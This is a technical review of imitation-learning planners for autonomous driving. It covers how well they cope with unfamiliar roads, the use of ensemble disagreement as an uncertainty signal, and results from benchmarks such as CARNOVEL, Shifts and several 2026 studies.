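Rhinehart and colleagues conclude from the average log-density of about 104 and the average goal term of −4 that the density mostly dominates the total, while the goal has a moderate influence. However, the sizes of these numbers depend on the unit of length. If the positions were in centimetres instead of metres, the average log-density would fall by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for each of the 80 coordinates, to about −264. The goal term involves only two coordinates and would fall to about −13, but the planner would still choose the same plans.

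The choice of plan depends on how much each term changes from one plan to another. The test with points on the wrong side of the road gives better evidence about this. The researchers had to loosen the goal tolerance for the density to outweigh the misplaced points, which suggests that the goal term was probably strong enough at the original setting to draw the car into the wrong lane.

Scores can still separate good plans from bad ones if the contexts are similar enough, and Rhinehart and colleagues tested this on 1,650 held-out scenes. They first planned to the expert's true final position in a separate set of validation scenes and set a threshold one standard deviation below the average total score. Any plan below the threshold counted as unreliable. They then gave the planner three types of goal:

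| Goal | Plans judged reliable |
|---|---|
| The expert's actual final position | 89.4% |
| A point 20 metres ahead on the route | 73.8% |
| The same point moved 2.5 metres off the road | 2.5% |

In an equal mix of expert goals and off-road goals, the threshold catches 97.5% of the bad plans, and 90.2% of the plans it flags are bad. This precision depends on the equal mix, because the threshold also flags 10.6% of plans to the expert's own destination. If only one plan in a hundred were bad, about 8.5% of the flagged plans would be bad.

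A more important limitation is that the researchers varied the goals but not the kind of road. The scenes were familiar, so the model had plenty of data on how experts drive in them, and it could give a low score to the unusual plan that an off-road goal forced the planner to accept. The test therefore does not show whether a low score would reveal a dangerous plan at a type of junction missing from the demonstrations.

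### CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues tested the model on such roads with CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built in CARLA from road features that Town01 does not have. All the systems learned only from demonstrations in Town01. The 27 test routes included seven with turns that are not right angles, four with hills, five with roundabouts and eleven in a set called BusyTown. Each system drove every route ten times, each time from a different random simulator state, for 270 trials in all. A trial succeeded only if the car reached its destination without any infraction, which is stricter than the earlier tests' standard of no collisions.

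Filos and colleagues' implementation of the deep imitative model succeeded in 74% of trials on abnormal turns, 70% on hills, 47% in BusyTown and 20% on roundabouts. They also write that the model scores "almost 0%" on roundabouts, which conflicts with the 20% in their table. The 20% is the safer figure because it is reported with a number of trials and a standard error. "Almost 0%" does fit Learning by Cheating, an imitator they mention alongside it, which succeeded in 8% of trials on roundabouts.

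Five routes are a small sample of roundabouts, and ten trials on the same route are not independent tests. Another imitation system in the comparison also scored 20%, with a standard error of zero, as would be expected if it completed the same one of the five routes every time and always failed on the other four.

Poor perception does not fully explain the failures. One version of Learning by Cheating takes its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state, which gives it accurate information about the scene. It succeeded in 65% of BusyTown trials, but in only 3% on abnormal turns, 5% on hills and none on roundabouts. The hard part was evidently turning a correct description of an unfamiliar road into a suitable plan.

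Filos and colleagues also tested whether the model's score could predict crashes. They collected 50 scenes in which its plans led to a crash and recorded the negative log-likelihood four seconds beforehand. A high value would mean that the model assigned the plan a low likelihood of coming from an expert. They found that this measure could not be used to detect the crashes, but that disagreement within an ensemble of models was a useful signal.

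This finding is compatible with the 97.5% from the earlier test, where a bad goal pushed the planner towards plans that scored poorly under the model. Before a crash in CARNOVEL, by contrast, the planner was following its highest-scoring plan, and that plan's score mainly reflects the spreads that the model predicts.

### Cars that stop and do not start again

The same design can also fail in its training town. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) trained a deep imitative model with the original settings and tested it on 100 tasks in each of the two towns. It failed 65% of tasks in Town01 and 74% in Town02. It collided with other cars in 25% and 44% of all tasks, respectively. In the other failures, the car stopped and was still almost motionless when time ran out at least fifteen seconds later. Researchers call this the inertia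 problem.

These results are far worse than the 92% and 100% success rates that Rhinehart and colleagues reported in the same towns. The tasks and software differed, and Samsami and colleagues describe their test streets as busy, so the gap has no single clear cause. It does show that a success rate measured in a town is a poor guide to performance there under other conditions.

The model's choice of speed caused much of the trouble. When the researchers made the car follow the model's planned path at a constant speed, regardless of traffic, it crashed in 71% of tasks in both towns. Letting the model choose the speed was only slightly better than this in Town01 and slightly worse in Town02.

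Samsami and colleagues attribute both types of failure to causal confusion. To fix this, their Causal Imitative Model keeps the planned path but predicts the speed separately. One network compresses a picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers, with a training objective that encourages each number to describe a different aspect of the scene. A statistical test then selects the numbers whose past values help predict the car's speed, a property known as Granger causality. Only two of the 128 numbers passed. One mostly reflected the positions of the cars in front and behind, and the other the number of cars ahead. Setting the speed from these two numbers reduced the failure rate to 20% in Town01 and 38% in Town02.

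Further tests only partly support the causal explanation. When the researchers used all 128 numbers instead of selecting two, the failure rates were 22% and 42%, so most of the improvement did not depend on removing the other 126. Changing how the network compressed the picture had a much larger effect. Without the pressure to separate aspects of the scene, the failure rates rose to 81% and 78%, mainly because the car got stuck.

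Selection helped more when data were scarce. After adapting the speed predictor to a third town with 100 examples, the failure rate was 29% with two numbers and 38% with all of them. But the statistical test measures predictive value, and identifies true causes only if the variables include everything relevant to the car's speed.

### Planners in 2026

The figures so far date from 2018 to 2021, and planners have changed considerably since then. Many now receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of raw sensor data. Some use diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into a plan through many small corrections. A diffusion planner learns a distribution over expert plans, but usually samples from it instead of searching for the highest-density plan. Its failures on unfamiliar roads are therefore evidence of how the learned distribution behaves there, and do not include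 the further errors that maximisation would add.

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners developed with nuPlan, a collection of driving recordings from American cities and Singapore. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 simulated scenarios in which the planner controls one car. In each scenario, the planner scores up to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, but a serious safety violation reduces the score to zero.

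| Driver | Basis of its decisions | nuPlan validation set | All new cities | Munich | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
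| CaRL | Reward | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 86.5 |

Canevaro and colleagues loosened several scoring limits for the new cities, so stricter scoring does not explain the losses. They did this because the original limits penalised safe human manoeuvres and would have cut the human score to about 65.

Diffusion Planner caused a collision in 21% of the new scenarios. In 37%, it covered less than a fifth of the distance the human driver covered, so getting stuck remains a problem. In these tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner did. When the simulated vehicles could react, Diffusion Planner got stuck much less often and its overall score rose to 49.4, but its collision rate also rose, to 28%.

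The new cities differ from the training data in street layout, numbers of pedestrians and cyclists, and driving habits. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these influences to future work, but they suggest that complex interactions with pedestrians account for the particularly low score in Munich. German driving habits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Diffusion Planner did no better in San Francisco than in the new cities overall.

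*Dash2Sim* (2026), which creates simulated roadworks from dashcam videos, gives clearer evidence about layout. A rule-based planner outscored the purely learned planners, including Diffusion Planner, by 20 to 35 points. Removing the moving road users had little effect on the scores, which suggests that the roadworks' layout was the main difficulty.

Planners can also fail when the road stays the same but something on it changes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) paired ordinary CARLA routes with altered versions at the same locations. On average, the success rates of seven learned driving models were 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the ordinary ones. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal state succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

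The largest losses came in situations that required behaviour rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting where vehicles or hay bales block the whole road. One model detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed. Another, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, lost about 70% of its combined score on blocked roads. In a more extreme test, the road was blocked by a wall, usually printed with a full-size picture of a road. The scores of the four strongest learned models fell from around 100 to zero. One of these models had a laser scanner, which measures distance and so should detect the wall whatever is printed on it.

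CaRL learned by trial and error from a reward, and it did best in the new cities. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that exploration during training put it in unusual situations that it had to recover from. They also note that its reward closely matches the benchmark's scoring, which may have given it an advantage. Training on a reward does not ensure success in new places, though. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three reward-trained agents learned to drive in CARLA's Town02 and then averaged success rates of only 5.8% to 14.3% in four other towns.

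Imitation planners are also sensitive to errors in carrying out their plans. Canevaro and colleagues added noise to the steering and acceleration commands in ordinary nuPlan scenarios. Strong noise drawn independently at each step reduced Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 63.4. When the noise persisted for about half a second at a time, the score fell to 52.9, and in one example the car drifted for several seconds before crossing into oncoming traffic. The drops occurred even though the imitation planners had trained on artificially disturbed positions to help them recover. CaRL scored at least 87 with either kind of noise.

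More encouragingly, *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli et al., 2026) reports that a planner trained only on simulated city streets, junctions and roundabouts in Parma also drove reliably on multi-lane highways and in unseen parts of the city. Flow matching is related to diffusion, but this planner always starts from the same point instead of random noise, so it produces a single plan for each scene. Its input is an overhead picture with the drivable surface, route and stopping places already marked. The researchers credit the planner's success to this input and to the smoothness of what flow matching learns.

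The surroundings changed less than in Canevaro and colleagues' tests, because training and testing used the same simulator, the same rule-based traffic and one city's map. The ten unfamiliar scenarios provided 100 trials. A simplified input is unlikely to be enough by itself, since the imitation planners that lost more than half their score in the new cities also had maps and object positions.

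## Robust imitative planning: using disagreement between models

A single expert density doesn't indicate how reliable its scores are. Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL to test a possible fix called robust imitative planning. This method trains several densities on the same demonstrations and looks for a plan that scores reasonably well under all of them. If one model scores a dangerous plan too highly on an unfamiliar road, the others may score it lower.

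### Training the models and combining their scores

The method uses K deep imitative models of the same design. Each starts from its own random weights and trains on N pairs drawn at random, with replacement, from the N demonstrations. A model's training set therefore repeats some pairs and typically includes only about 63% of the originals. Filos and colleagues treat the trained models as a rough sample from the posterior, the probability distribution over network weights given the demonstrations, because the exact posterior cannot be computed for networks of this size. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and randomly switches off some of its units to get different versions of it.

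Each model k gives a plan y its own log-score, log q_k(y|x). The variance of these scores measures disagreement:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y|x)]

A low variance means that the models give the plan similar scores, whether high or low. Filos and colleagues use a high variance as a sign of an unfamiliar context, but the car still has to do something there. Their planner therefore also changes the objective. In place of one model's log-score it uses a combination of all K, to which it adds the goal likelihood as before. They propose two ways of combining the scores:

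- The worst-case rule maximises min_k log q_k(y|x) + log p(G|y).
- The averaging rule maximises (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(y|x) + log p(G|y).

The worst-case rule is a form of pessimistic planning, which scores each plan by the lowest score any plausible model gives it and picks the plan with the highest of these scores. For comparison, Filos and colleagues tested a best-case rule that uses each plan's highest score across the models.

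Taking the minimum only makes sense for a limited set of models. An exact posterior may give a tiny probability to absurd models, and every plan would get a terrible score from at least one of them. Filos and colleagues mention softer alternatives, such as averaging over the worst fraction of models or subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

### Three plans scored by three models

Suppose a car faces an unfamiliar junction and the planner is comparing three plans that reach the goal equally well. Plans A and B end in a crash, and plan C is safe. The scores below are invented, but the example follows one by Filos and colleagues in which two of three models each give their highest score to a different catastrophic plan.

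| | Crash plan A | Crash plan B | Safe plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −9 | −3 |
| Model 2 | −10 | −1 | −3 |
| Model 3 | −8 | −7 | −4 |
| Minimum | −10 | −9 | **−4** |
| Average of the logs | −6.3 | −5.7 | **−3.3** |
| Maximum | **−1** | **−1** | −3 |
| Log of the average likelihood | −2.098 | **−2.096** | −3.24 |
| Variance | 14.9 | 11.6 | 0.2 |

A planner using only model 1 would follow A and crash, and one using only model 2 would follow B and crash. C ranks first under both the minimum and the average of the logs, because A and B each score very low under two of the models. Under the maximum, A and B tie for first place, because only each plan's highest score counts.

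The log of the average likelihood also ranks a crash plan highest, with B narrowly ahead. To calculate it, one converts the three log-scores to densities, averages them, and takes the logarithm of the result. This is what Bayesian model averaging normally means, because the average of the densities is the predictive density for the expert's plan when one does not know which model is right. Filos and colleagues present their averaging rule as Bayesian model averaging, but their formula averages the logarithms. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the rule more accurately as a geometric mean.

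The log of the average likelihood is never more than ln K below the highest of the K log-scores. With three models that is 1.1 nats, so scoring plans this way is almost the same as taking the maximum. When the logs are averaged instead, any one model can lower a plan's score without limit. Bayesian model averaging in the usual sense averages the likelihoods, so it would probably behave more like the best-case rule, and results for the rule that averages logs are not evidence about it.

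Filos and colleagues also offer a justification that does fit their formula. They treat each model's log-score as the utility of a separate task and weight each task by its model's probability. The plan with the highest weighted sum is then Pareto efficient, meaning no other plan scores higher under one model without scoring lower under another.

Both rules have weaknesses that the example can show. Suppose model 2's scores all drop by 10 nats. Its ranking of the plans stays the same, and so does the ranking by the average of the logs. But model 2 now supplies the minimum for every plan (−20 for A, −11 for B and −13 for C), so the worst-case rule amounts to planning with model 2 alone and chooses crash plan B. A minor difference between networks could cause a drop of about this size. For a plan with eighty coordinates, a model that predicts spreads 13% wider than the others gives its best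 plan a score about 10 nats lower.

A compromise between the models can also be worse than any model's own choice. Suppose there is a barrier in the middle of the road, and one model's density peaks two metres to its left while another's peaks two metres to its right, both with a standard deviation of half a metre. Considering only the final position, a plan that goes left loses nothing under the first model and 32 nats under the second, while a plan that hits the barrier loses 8 nats under each. The barrier plan's minimum and average scores are both −8, compared with −32 and −16 for going left or right, so both rules choose the plan that hits the barrier. The variance of its scores is zero. As at the T-junction, the chosen plan is an average of the good ones, here because each model has only one peak. If both models had learned that experts pass on either side, the problem would disappear.

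*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead forms a mixture of the Gaussians from an ensemble of imitators, then treats it as a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. In the barrier example, this Gaussian would also be centred on the barrier, but its standard deviation would grow from half a metre to about 2.1 metres, so it would still show the disagreement. Averaging the logs leaves the standard deviation at half a metre.

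### Errors that all the models share

If all three models instead give crash plan A a score of −1 and the other scores stay the same, A's minimum, average, maximum and log of the average likelihood are all −1. A then beats the safe plan under every rule, although it ties with the other crash plan under the maximum. The variance of A's scores is zero, so checking for disagreement between the models would not reveal the problem either.

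The models in an ensemble share an architecture, a training objective and a set of demonstrations. Resampling changes how often each recording appears but adds no new ones, so if the original demonstrations don't include a roundabout, the resampled sets won't either. All K models may also learn to rely on the same misleading cue, such as the kerb beside the stop lines.

Suppose that the error in each model's score for a plan has a standard deviation σ and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of the K scores then has an error with variance

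σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. The earlier example compared a safe plan with a crash plan that should score 8 nats lower. With an error of 10 nats, the crash plan had a 29% chance of scoring higher. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces that chance to 10%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 23%, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 21%.

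Disagreement also understates the error when the models' errors are correlated. If each model's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected variance between the models' scores (dividing by K − 1) is σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, models that are each typically wrong by 10 nats have scores with a standard deviation of only about 3 nats.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a similar result for groups of automated judges that score an AI system's outputs. Disagreement between the judges measures only the part of their error that differs from judge to judge. Identifying the part they share requires an external reference or further assumptions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input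 with the training inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether its members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

On CARNOVEL, Filos and colleagues' two rules did better than the best-case rule on every set of routes:

| Routes | Best case | Average of the logs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 69 ± 9% | 84 ± 14% | 87 ± 14% |
| Hills | 75 ± 0% | 97.5 ± 8% | 87.5 ± 13% |
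| Roundabouts | 6 ± 10% | 38 ± 6% | 42 ± 6% |
| BusyTown | 51 ± 21% | 65 ± 23% | 63 ± 5% |

Over all 270 trials, the averaging rule succeeded in about 70% and the worst-case rule in 69%, compared with 53% for a single model and 51% for the best-case rule. The best-case rule also uses several models, so training more models evidently does not help by itself. The benefit comes from letting a low score from one model count against a plan, as both the averaging and worst-case rules do. The results do not clearly favor either of these two rules.

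Filos and colleagues label the ± values as standard errors, but the numbers match standard deviations across ten rounds in which the car drives each route once. For example, if the car completed all four hills in nine rounds and three hills in the other, the mean would be 97.5% and the standard deviation 7.9, the values reported for the averaging rule. If the ± values are standard deviations, the standard error of each average is about a third of the stated value.

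It would also mean that the car's performance on each route varied little from round to round. The roundabout results look as if the car completed two of the five routes in nearly every round under the worst-case rule, and one of the five with a single model. The improvement from 20% to 42% could therefore come from completing about one more roundabout. The ± values do not include the uncertainty from testing only five roundabouts and four hills.

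Infraction rates improved less uniformly. The worst-case rule had fewer infractions per kilometre than the single model on all four sets. On hills, the rate fell from 6.9 to 1.8. Averaging the logs reduced the rate on hills to 0.3, but on abnormal turns the rate rose from 5.6 to 7.9 although more trials succeeded. Many of these figures have reported errors nearly as large as the figures themselves. A planner that usually fails can also have a relatively low infraction rate. On roundabouts, Learning by Cheating had 3.7 infractions per kilometre, fewer than the worst-case rule's 4.3, but it succeeded in only 8% of trials.

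The planner's search method also mattered. Filos and colleagues tried replacing gradient ascent with a library of 64 typical expert plans, obtained by grouping the demonstrations. Scoring only these plans was about twenty times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes. It was not useful in unfamiliar ones, even though a restricted search has fewer chances to find an overrated plan. This is probably because a library drawn from Town01 contains few plans shaped like a roundabout or an odd-angled turn.

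### Recorded drives in Boston and Singapore

Filos and colleagues also tested the method on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. The planner received no destination, and the researchers compared its chosen plan with what the driver did next. This test is open-loop: no car carries out the plan, so errors cannot compound.

The worst-case rule was the most accurate in both cities. On average, its plan ended 7.45 metres from the driver's true position in Boston and 8.09 metres in Singapore, compared with 8.22 and 8.91 metres for a single model. Averaging the logs came second and the best-case rule third. The differences are large relative to the reported errors, which are about 0.1 metres or less.

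These results show that an ensemble predicts ordinary drivers about 9% better on this measure. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar contexts, because Filos and colleagues used the dataset's existing split and could not ensure that the test scenes differed from the training scenes. The best-case rule also beat the single model here, unlike on roundabouts, so part of the gain may come from having more models. *Shifts* (2021) later applied the same scoring method to recorded drives with a deliberate change of location between training and test.

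### Disagreement as a crash warning

In CARNOVEL, disagreement within the ensemble gave a useful warning of crashes, while the single model's negative log-likelihood did not. However, Filos and colleagues collected a separate set of 50 crash scenes for each method, so they did not compare the two signals on the same scenes.

The variance can be high even when the models agree about where to go. Suppose that two models predict the same centres for an eighty-coordinate plan, but one predicts spreads 10% narrower. Their scores for the plan that follows those centres differ by 8.4 nats, which gives a variance of about 18, higher than that of crash plan A in the example. An alarm threshold therefore has to allow for some harmless disagreement, and nobody can set it from first principles.

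Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) had similar difficulties with an earlier imitator in CARLA, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*. They ran the network 20 times on each input with dropout and measured how much its steering and throttle outputs varied. Several of their measures were too noisy to use alone, so they combined them into one score by trial and error. This score predicted infractions in a town outside the training data, but the trade-off between missed infractions and false alarms differed between navigation commands, such as turning or going straight. They concluded that each command needs its own threshold.

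### Asking an expert for help

Pessimistic planning cannot help when no plan scores well under all the models, or when the models agree on a bad one. Filos and colleagues propose adaptive robust imitative planning for the first case. At each step, the system chooses a plan with one of the rules above and computes the variance of that plan's scores across the models. If the variance exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the system retrains its models on the expert's demonstrations. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous scenes.

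In principle this fixes the cause of the problem, because the demonstrations grow to include the new kind of road. It resembles DAgger, except that the expert is needed only when the models disagree. Cui and colleagues had used the same idea the year before. Their system handed control to a human when its uncertainty score had been high for a short period, so that the expert could step in before the car made a string of mistakes. In DAgger-style training with human drivers, control passes back and forth at random, which makes it hard for people to drive naturally.

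Cui and colleagues compared three ways of collecting driving data with 12 volunteers, who drove for two hours in total under each condition. In the first, control switched at random. In the second, the researchers disturbed the car's steering so that the driver had to recover. In the third, control switched when the network was uncertain. For an equal amount of driving, data from the third condition improved the imitator most.

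Filos and colleagues tested their version on the CARNOVEL tasks that their planner handled worst, with CARLA's autopilot as the expert. Success rates rose with the number of new demonstrations. They acknowledge two limitations but did not try to solve them. The system needs many demonstrations to adapt, and training on them can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it learned earlier. For example, a car that learned roundabouts this way might get worse at ordinary junctions.

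Filos and colleagues also write that the adaptive version can adapt to any distribution shift, which is too strong. If all the models give crash plan A a score of −1, the variance is zero and the system never queries the expert. It can learn only from situations where its models disagree. The method also assumes that an expert can take over within moments, which is realistic for a test car with a safety driver but not for an empty taxi. They suggest that a car without an expert could switch to a safe default behaviour, though stopping, for example, is not safe everywhere.

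*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide when a driving agent should request advice, but its ensemble predicts future rewards instead of expert plans.

### A test in busy towns

Samsami and colleagues tested robust imitative planning on busy streets, where it did worse than a single deep imitative model. It failed 77% of tasks in Town01 and 83% in Town02, compared with 65% and 74% for the single model. In Town01, the ensemble got stuck about as often as the single model (42% against 40%) but collided more often (35% against 25%). In Town02, it got stuck much more often (43% against 30%) and collided slightly less often (40% against 44%).

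With 100 tasks per town, chance could explain part of the difference, but there is no sign of an improvement. A plausible reason is that the models make the same errors. Samsami and colleagues attribute these failures to causal confusion, and all the models learn from the same recordings that a stationary car stays stationary. Town01 was also the training town, so its road layouts were familiar and the models were less likely to disagree there. The researchers did not measure disagreement, so this explanation remains untested.

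### A planner that relies on road geometry

Two years after CARNOVEL appeared, another planner did better on it without an ensemble. In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) divided the task into parts and learned only some of them from demonstrations.

Their system first turns a camera image into an overhead representation that emphasises obstacles. A learned density then scores possible goals a short time ahead, each consisting of a position, a speed and a heading. So the density covers four numbers instead of a whole plan. The system expresses the position as a distance along the road and an offset from the line the car should follow, which it obtains by fitting a smooth curve through the route points. Finally, a controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to reach the goal.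 It uses a simple model of a car, in which the heading changes at a rate of

v tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. Every path it produces is therefore one that the modelled car can drive.

| Routes | Worst-case rule | Francis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 87% | 83% |
| Hills | 87.5% | 100% |
| Roundabouts | 42% | 80% |
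| BusyTown | 63% | 76% |

The success rate, weighted by the number of routes, is about 82%, compared with 69% for the worst-case rule. The gain is greatest on roundabouts, and the choice of coordinates may explain much of it. In these coordinates, continuing fifteen metres along the road without leaving its line is the same goal on a straight street and on a roundabout. The route points supply the curve, so a plan that would be unfamiliar in ordinary coordinates becomes familiar, and the learned density does not have to extrapolate.

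The comparison has several weaknesses. Francis and colleagues appear to have copied the older results from the 2020 paper, since the success rates are identical to the second decimal place. Their planner used a camera, while the earlier one used a laser scanner. They warn that changes between versions of CARLA make some older results incomparable, and they did not test which part of their system produced the gain. Their planner also had more infractions in BusyTown, with 5.5 per kilometre against 3.2 for the worst-case rule. Still, a planner trained in Town01 could clearly do better than 42% on roundabouts, and the further improvement did not require any measure of uncertainty.

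### When disagreement is a poor guide to danger

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reports a case in which an ensemble made planning worse. The ensemble consisted of learned dynamics models, which predict what will happen after an action, rather than expert densities, which score whether an expert would take it. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, the planner sampled 50 random action sequences, predicted where each would lead and chose the one predicted to end nearest the goal.

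With an ensemble of three models, the robot collided in 38% of 200 trials. It collided in 18% with a single model of the same type, and in 12% and 14% with two other single models. Yet the ensemble predicted the robot's observations more accurately than two of the three single models. This ensemble averaged its members' predictions, so the result does not test pessimistic planning.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to using disagreement as a warning, Wang penalized plans on which the models disagreed. Collisions rose from 26% without the penalty to 30% with a small one and 34% with a large one. With 200 trials per setting, the rise might be partly chance, but the penalty did not produce the intended drop.

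Wang's explanation is that uncertainty and danger occurred in different places. The models disagreed most in open areas with little training data. They disagreed little near moving obstacles, because an obstacle is easy to predict once the robot has seen it. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and it was slightly negative near moving obstacles. The penalty on disagreement therefore pushed the robot out of open space into narrow gaps where its models agreed. Penalising plans that passed close to obstacles worked much better, reducing collisions to 1%. A small network trained on past collisions reduced them to 14%.

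The reversal may not hold for expert densities. All the members of a dynamics-model ensemble can correctly predict that a plan will crash into a wall, and so agree. The members of an expert-density ensemble can also agree about that plan, but in a familiar context they would all give it a very low score, so the planner would avoid it. Wang also limits the claim to tasks where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and a small change in its path can cause a collision, but driving has both features. In either kind of ensemble, disagreement measures how poorly the data determine the models, which is only indirectly related to danger.

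Disagreement may also become less reliable in less familiar situations. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined an ensemble attached to DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict the effects of its actions. Near the training data, predictions with more disagreement tended to have larger errors, but this relationship weakened further away. Vakalis tried to correct for this by combining disagreement with a measure of how well the training data covered each case. On two held-out test sets, the combined score ranked the errors less well, while the system's built-in disagreement remained informative on both.

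## Real driving logs and translated text: the Shifts tests

CARNOVEL is a simulation, and the nuScenes recordings did not separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. *Shifts* makes that separation with real traffic. It tests the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues on recordings from cities the models had never seen, and checks whether the change can be detected from the models' scores. The paper also tests machine translation, where a system likewise searches for an output with a high likelihood. The scores behaved quite differently in that test.

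### Moscow, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

The driving data are 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded in six places by self-driving cars from Yandex, a Russian technology company. The first five seconds of each scene are the context, from which a model forecasts another vehicle's path over the next five. The cars' perception software had already located the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, so the models receive an overhead picture, 128 metres on each side, of the map and the moving objects. A plan here is a forecast path of 25 positions, a fifth of a second apart, so it has 50 coordinates.

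The researchers compared each forecast with the path the other vehicle actually took. As in the nuScenes test, no car drove any of these plans.

Training used 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain, sleet or snow. The evaluation set contains another 26,865 dry Moscow scenes, which count as familiar, and 9,939 shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather. The researchers left out Moscow's wet and snowy scenes, so every shifted scene comes from a new city. The published counts imply that at most about a fifth of the shifted evaluation scenes have rain, sleet or snow. The results therefore mostly concern a change of city and provide little evidence about the effect of weather alone.

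The researchers also favoured scenes where Yandex's existing forecasting system had made mistakes. The familiar scenes are therefore harder than average Moscow traffic, which may make them more difficult to tell apart from the shifted ones.

*Shifts* compares the deep imitative model, which uses an autoregressive flow, with a simpler recurrent network that processes the path one step at a time. Both assign a Gaussian to each position given the earlier ones, as in the expert density described at the start. During training, the recurrent network predicted each position from earlier positions it had sampled itself, instead of the recorded ones. This trained it to continue from its own errors, and its forecasts improved significantly.

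Each of the K models in an ensemble samples ten paths. Every model then scores all the paths, and the system keeps the five with the highest average log-scores. The system doesn't use gradient ascent, so even with five models it searches only fifty random samples.

### Errors in the new cities

The simplest error measure is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the five forecasts. The researchers also introduced a corrected negative log-likelihood. It places a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one metre around every position in every forecast:

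−ln [Σ_d c_d Π_t N(s*_t; s_t^(d), I)] − T ln 2π

Here s*_t is the vehicle's true position at step t, s_t^(d) is its position in forecast d, I is the identity matrix, T is 25, and c_d is the weight the system gives to forecast d. The weights sum to one. If a single forecast has all the weight, the measure equals half the sum of the squared distances. A path that is one metre off at every step then scores 12.5, and one that is two metres off scores 50. The spreads the models predict affect the measure only through the weights and the choice of paths.

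| Models | Closest forecast, familiar | Closest forecast, shifted | Corrected log-loss, familiar | Corrected log-loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recurrent | 0.83 m | 1.08 m | 60.20 | 98.82 |
| Five recurrent | 0.78 m | 1.01 m | 57.75 | 95.00 |
| One flow | 0.76 m | 0.94 m | 50.50 | 76.00 |
| Five flow | 0.73 m | 0.92 m | 51.19 | 78.85 |

In the new cities, the closest forecast was 24% to 31% further from the truth, and the corrected log-loss rose by 50% to 65%. The log-loss rose more partly because it squares the distances, so a few very poor forecasts can dominate it. Using five models instead of one reduced most of the errors slightly, but they still rose by about the same percentage in the new cities.

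On the corrected log-loss, five flow models did slightly worse than one in the shifted scenes, at 78.85 against 76.00. The difference is small, and five models did better than one in the shifted development scenes, which came from three other towns. One possible reason for the worse result is that a single model keeps the best five of ten samples, while five models keep the best five of fifty. The stronger selection favours paths near the peak of the learned density, and if the peak is in the wrong place, all five forecasts may miss. But the recurrent networks improved under the same selection, so this can't be the whole explanation.

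### A score that ranks errors but does not detect the shift

The system also gives each forecast request a single uncertainty score, U. The paper's appendix explains how. For K models and the five chosen paths y_1, …, y_5,

U(x) = −(1/5) Σ_d [(1/K) Σ_k log q_k(y_d|x)]

U is the negative of an average log-likelihood, whereas the useful crash warnings in CARNOVEL came from the variance between the models' log-likelihoods. If two models both assign a path a log-likelihood of −10 nats, the average is −10 and the variance is zero. If one assigns 0 and the other −20, the variance rises to 100, but the average, and therefore U, stays the same.

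The researchers also tried a version that subtracts the standard deviation from the average, so that disagreement raises U. Disagreement is still only one part of that score, and they did not test it alone.

On the evaluation set, U separated shifted from familiar scenes with a ROC-AUC of 50.9% to 52.8%, where 50% is chance. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference. The best version, which also used dropout, reached 54.5%. On the development set, one version scored as low as 46.7%. So the average likelihood was almost useless for recognising a new city. This does not refute the CARNOVEL result about variance, because nobody measured variance alone here.

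U still contained information about errors. *Shifts* measures this by replacing the forecasts with the true paths, starting with those that have the highest U, and averaging the remaining error over the whole process. If U were random, the result would be half the original error. For five recurrent networks, the result was 10.57 on the corrected log-loss, compared with 32.6 for a random U. For five flow models, it was 15.16, compared with 28.4. A person who could correct only some of the forecasts would do much better by choosing those with the highest U than by choosing at random.

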